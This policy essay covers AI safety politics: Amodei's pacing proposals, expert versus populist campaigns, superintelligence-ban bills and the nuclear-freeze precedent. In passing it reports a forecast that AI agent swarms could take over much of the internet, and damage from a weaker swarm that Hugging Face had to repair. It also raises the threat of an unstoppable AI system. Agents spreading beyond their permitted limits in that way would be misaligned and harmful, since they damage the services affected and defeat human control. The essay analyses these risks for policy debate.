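Competition law is one reason AI companies can't simply agree to slow down. Rivals that agree to delay their products look a lot like a cartel, which the Sherman Act forbids, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. The anti-monopoly laws that populists want to strengthen therefore make it harder for companies to arrange a slowdown themselves. Congress could solve this by ordering the slowdown, or by granting a narrow exemption and supervising how companies use it.

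### Amodei's plan

On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September.

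Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for laws. The essay appeared on 30 November, about two weeks after Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest such offering in history. He proposed five elements:

1. Companies would assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block training or release.
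3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Like Trahan, he also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed. He would leave companies liable for harm even if they had complied with every rule. thezvi supports both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

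The waiting period would matter most if AI research became very fast. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model takes 90 days to help build its successor. A 90-day wait would cut the number of new generations from about four a year to two. If building a successor took only a week, the same wait would cut the number from 52 a year to fewer than four. But the rule limits how often companies build a new generation, not how large an advance each one is. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

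Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The last two reasons, unlike the first, would apply even if China also paused, so he seems to disagree with PauseAI about the danger as well as about diplomacy.

Nothing binding had followed by 5 December, but five days is too soon to conclude much. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, notes that the September call had brought no new laws and no real enforcement after eleven weeks.

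### Point by point

| | Expert-led safety advocacy | Populist, labour, religious and local campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Researchers, think tanks, company employees and executives | Politicians, union leaders, clergy, parents, neighbours |
| Which harm comes first | Loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons | Lost jobs, harm to children, electricity bills, billionaires' power |
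| What counts as evidence | Experiments, incident reports, forecasts | Testimony, lawsuits, working experience, polls |
| Remedy | Testing, audits, pacing; for some, a pause | Liability, bargaining rights, moratoriums, bans |
| Lever | Access to officials and companies, technical knowledge | Votes, strikes, lawsuits, planning hearings |
| Money | Technology donors, foundations, sometimes AI companies | Union dues, collections, small donations; for some newer groups, safety donors too |
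| Typical failure | Agreements that bind nobody | Victories that cover one town or employer |

Megan Garcia can describe what happened to her son, but one death can't show how often chatbots do harm. Researchers who estimate the chance of a disaster that would kill millions have a different problem, because nobody can check their estimates in advance. When experts testify beside parents, the experts can explain how widespread a danger might be, and the parents make it much harder for senators to treat it as science fiction.

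Expert-led advocacy and public protest overlap, because some protests also aim to persuade people inside AI companies. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the San Francisco march in March, had earlier spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind with Denys Sheremet. They wanted the company to stop releasing models if every other company did. Four months later, a journalist at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause that all the other companies joined, and he answered "I think so". Trazzi says he chose demands that company leaders and employees could accept and did not try to attract the largest possible crowd.

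Money also moves between expert-led groups and public movements, as the Center for AI Safety's loan to Humans First shows. Unions and churches are the clearest exceptions, since their members funded them long before anyone worried about superintelligence. This makes them harder to dismiss as fronts for other groups, and they could keep campaigning even if every safety donor lost interest.

### One prohibition, two routes

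The proposal to prohibit superintelligence shows what experts and public movements can each contribute. At Asilomar, experts agreed that people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for everyone's benefit. This principle concerns whom superintelligence should serve, on the assumption that somebody might build it. The 2025 statement shifted the burden of proof to the people who want to build it. Experts also pointed out that inspectors could enforce a limit by tracking advanced chips.

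Bannon and Beck's signatures brought the demand to an audience that researchers could not have reached. Sanders heard the case from Hinton and others, and he and Casar turned it into a bill that supporters could ask their representatives to vote for. They also changed the demand by making the ban permanent and defining superintelligence more broadly. Their definition covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", as well as those able to dominate people, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The institute's definition requires a system to outperform all humans. Under the bill, a court would have to decide which humans and which tasks to compare, and some companies would dispute those choices.

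Politicians made the demand simpler and stronger, but less precise. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, had defended the 2025 text as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, a description that would not fit the Sanders–Casar bill.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a third version, with "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, they added that even perfectly aligned AI (AI that shares human goals) might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This concedes a good deal to the pro-human movement, because many safety researchers have treated alignment as the solution, while a bishop or union leader would object to being governed by any machine, even a kind one. But OpenAI can accept a limit relative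 to people more easily than a ban, because the limit still allows superintelligence and companies would help decide where each threshold lies.

### What experts hold against the populists

Experts complain that campaigners use weak claims, and their usual example is data centres' water use. Understanding AI reports that more than a hundred people spoke against a data centre at a hearing in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025, and almost two-thirds of them mentioned water. An analysis by the news site Heatmap found that water was the reason opponents gave most often in press accounts nationwide. Understanding AI calls the issue greatly exaggerated, because data centres use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure.

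The national figures support the experts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023, and about 211 billion more indirectly, at the power stations that supply them. American farmers withdraw as much as the two combined for irrigation roughly every two days. Data centres' share of water use can be just as small locally. The project that Ivan DelSol opposes in Imperial County could use 260 million gallons a year, but the local irrigation district has annual rights to about a trillion gallons of Colorado River water, nearly 4,000 times as much.

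The farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, have a better case. The Snyders fear the use of four million gallons of water a day, which would supply the homes of about 50,000 people, in a town of about a thousand. Whether their wells would suffer depends on the local groundwater, which can't be determined from a national average. Water use is therefore sometimes a good reason to oppose a particular building, even though it is a poor argument against AI in general.

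Relying on objections to data centers' water use is also risky for campaigners. A developer can install closed cooling systems, which reuse the same water but usually need more electricity. This mostly removes the objection without changing the AI inside the building. Higher electricity bills are a firmer complaint.

Experts also object to blunt remedies. A moratorium on data centres blocks those that would serve hospitals as well as those for chatbot companies, and it may only move construction to another state or country. Campaigners can reply that a county can see whether a building is going up, while more precise remedies need measurements nobody can yet make. Some experts agree that regulators lack these measurements. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that regulators don't know how to judge reliably how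 dangerous a model might become. They fear that approving models one at a time would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

The experts worry about partisanship mostly because it could cost them votes. Climate change became a Democratic cause in the United States, and laws to limit it became much harder to pass. AI safety groups and Sanders's allies have already supported rival candidates. In March 2026, a super PAC led by safety advocate Brad Carson supported Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, who narrowly won her primary against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, left the February march in London complaining of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to support.

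In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin finds AI less partisan in Congress than Trump's opposition to binding rules suggests. He thinks both parties might support whistleblower protections, incident reports to Congress, better security against model theft, and "kill switches". In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to be able to shut it down.

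Populists can fairly answer that they have done more than the experts to win over conservatives. Bannon persuades conservatives who would never read a safety report, and Chip Roy called for putting "humans first" at an assembly where Sanders also spoke. Trying to stay nonpartisan didn't protect the experts from political attacks, since David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering months before anyone drafted the Declaration.

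### What populists hold against the experts

The most damaging objection is that the experts are too close to the industry. Altman and Amodei signed the statement on extinction risk and kept building the systems it warned about. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the regulations Amodei proposes would depend on institutions controlled by Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruists. The article is partisan opinion and exaggerates this control, but evaluators with financial or personal ties to a company would have a conflict of interest.

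Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In the United States, those supervisors work for public agencies, and strict rules limit their financial ties to the banks they examine. But METR, the kind of evaluator he has in mind, is a private nonprofit. A law could require evaluators to disclose their funding and require all developers to pay a fee that funds them. Such a law would be a very small burden on Anthropic if its intentions are good.

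Sacks makes the common charge of "regulatory capture". Congress could address most of it by exempting small developers, as California's SB 53 largely does. But small models that anyone can download may also be dangerous, and an exemption based only on company size could leave some of them uncovered.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, judges Anthropic by its lobbying. He agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. If this is right, it counts heavily against the credit Anthropic earned by cautiously supporting SB 1047 in 2024. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which is a good test.

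Bullock, Yoon and Westover all come from the expert side, so the objection about industry ties applies to some advocates much more than to others. The Future of Life Institute partly accepted this objection when it left the companies out of the New Orleans meeting. But excluding insiders has a drawback, because outsiders learned of the danger in OpenAI's systems partly from current and former employees.

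Populists also complain that experts worry about distant harms while people are losing jobs now, a complaint older than the movement. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2017 but wrote that he worried much more about unemployment than about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that neither worry reduces the other, at least in the short run. The harms are also less distant than they were. In September Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet. This is a forecast, and Amodei sells AI, but Hugging Face has already had to repair the damage from a weaker swarm.

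The last complaint is about authority. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose district is in Silicon Valley, said AI leaders behave like "a priesthood" speaking Latin to keep everyone else uninformed, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). He asked Amodei to state his estimate of the chance of catastrophe and called for a ban on self-improving AI, with civil and criminal penalties. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere but objects to letting an industry police itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning the race.

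Amodei answers that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies alone, which is why he asked for laws. This answers Karpf well, but not Khanna's complaint about jargon. The Declaration has the same problem, because its ban depends on a scientific consensus that most citizens couldn't check. People who accept expert judgment on the safety of aircraft and drugs may not mind, but in those cases an elected legislature can usually overrule the regulator.

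### A position outside both camps

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject an assumption behind each camp. They plot attitudes to AI on two axes: how seriously people take its power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional rules and how quickly organisations change.

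They place many AI chief executives among those who take AI's power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks. They put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same group, because people who think society's safety depends mainly on slowing AI's progress also assume that capability decides everything. The opposite group treats existing jobs and institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. The example they give is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, which resembles the Teamsters' position.

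Kapoor and colleagues want to take seriously both AI's power and the bottlenecks that limit its effects. They agree with sceptics that the years needed for clinical trials are an obstacle to AI soon curing most diseases, but they ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. For dangerous uses of AI, they favour many defences at once and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients after a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or a swarm of AI agents. They accept that slowing AI can give society more time, but they don't think the goal should be to preserve the status quo.

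The main disagreement is about how fast AI can improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced quickly, and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. Amodei says AI's growing ability to build its successors has driven much faster progress since the summer. Both could be right if AI mostly speeds up the parts of research that are easy to check, such as making code run faster. But if Amodei's account is closer to the truth, hospitals and governments may have only months to prepare, and they rarely change that quickly.

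Resilience is worth funding on almost any view, because it helps against ordinary crime as well as advanced AI. It helps much less against an AI system that nobody can stop, because recovery requires people to still be in charge. The chart also leaves out ownership. Sanders would still object if reformed institutions adopted AI slowly and sensibly while a handful of companies owned all of it.

### The nuclear freeze

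The closest precedent for an alliance between specialists and a mass movement is the campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Other specialists were then negotiating or criticising complicated limits on particular weapons, but her demand was simple enough to fit on a leaflet.

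The nuclear freeze movement spread quickly. Up to a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that November voters in eight of the nine states that held referendums supported a freeze. America's Catholic bishops published a letter against the arms race in May 1983. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution the same month, then voted within weeks to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected the freeze.

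Many arms control specialists disliked the nuclear freeze proposal. They argued that a freeze would preserve Soviet advantages, stop both countries from replacing vulnerable weapons with ones that were less tempting to attack, and be hard to verify. Forsberg replied that a complete freeze would be easier to check than a partial one, because any new missile would be a violation. Supporters of a total ban on superintelligence can make the same argument against case-by-case approval.

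The movement still gave specialists influence they had lacked. President Ronald Reagan, who had been in no hurry to negotiate, opened talks on long-range weapons in the same month as the New York rally. Several moderate members of Congress who knew the subject well agreed to support some MX missiles if Reagan negotiated more flexibly. Trading audits for a single set of national AI rules would be a similar bargain, and it would probably disappoint marchers too.

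Specialists helped the cause in return by showing that agreements could be enforced. In 1986, American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, installed instruments near the main Soviet test site to show that outsiders could detect underground explosions. AI researchers could do something similar by working with Chinese colleagues to demonstrate a way to confirm what a large computing site is being used for without exposing a company's secrets.

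In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protesters in America and Europe much of the credit. Others emphasise Gorbachev's reforms or Reagan's military build-up. The freeze campaign had also shrunk after Reagan won 49 states in 1984, well before the treaty. The movement probably helped start negotiations, but it is much harder to show that it determined their result.

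Residents of Box Elder County, Utah, may see a parallel in the local opposition to the MX missile. The government first planned to move the missiles among thousands of shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers worried about land and water, and in 1981 the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints came out against the plan. Reagan cancelled it that October, and the Air Force later put 50 of the missiles in existing silos in Wyoming.

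AI campaigns differ from the nuclear freeze movement in several ways. Governments owned nuclear weapons, so the freeze movement could put pressure directly on the people who controlled them. Private companies own most advanced AI, and some of their customers would miss it. Hiroshima had also shown everyone what nuclear weapons did, while nobody has seen a superintelligence. And the freeze movement never had to decide whether to trust arms makers who were asking for limits, as AI campaigners must now decide about Altman and Amodei.

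Verification may be the most important difference between nuclear arms control and a pause on AI training. Satellites could count missile silos, and a missile in a silo did not improve by itself. Inspectors could find the largest data centres too, but a pause on training new models would leave existing models running, and developers could keep finding better ways to use them.
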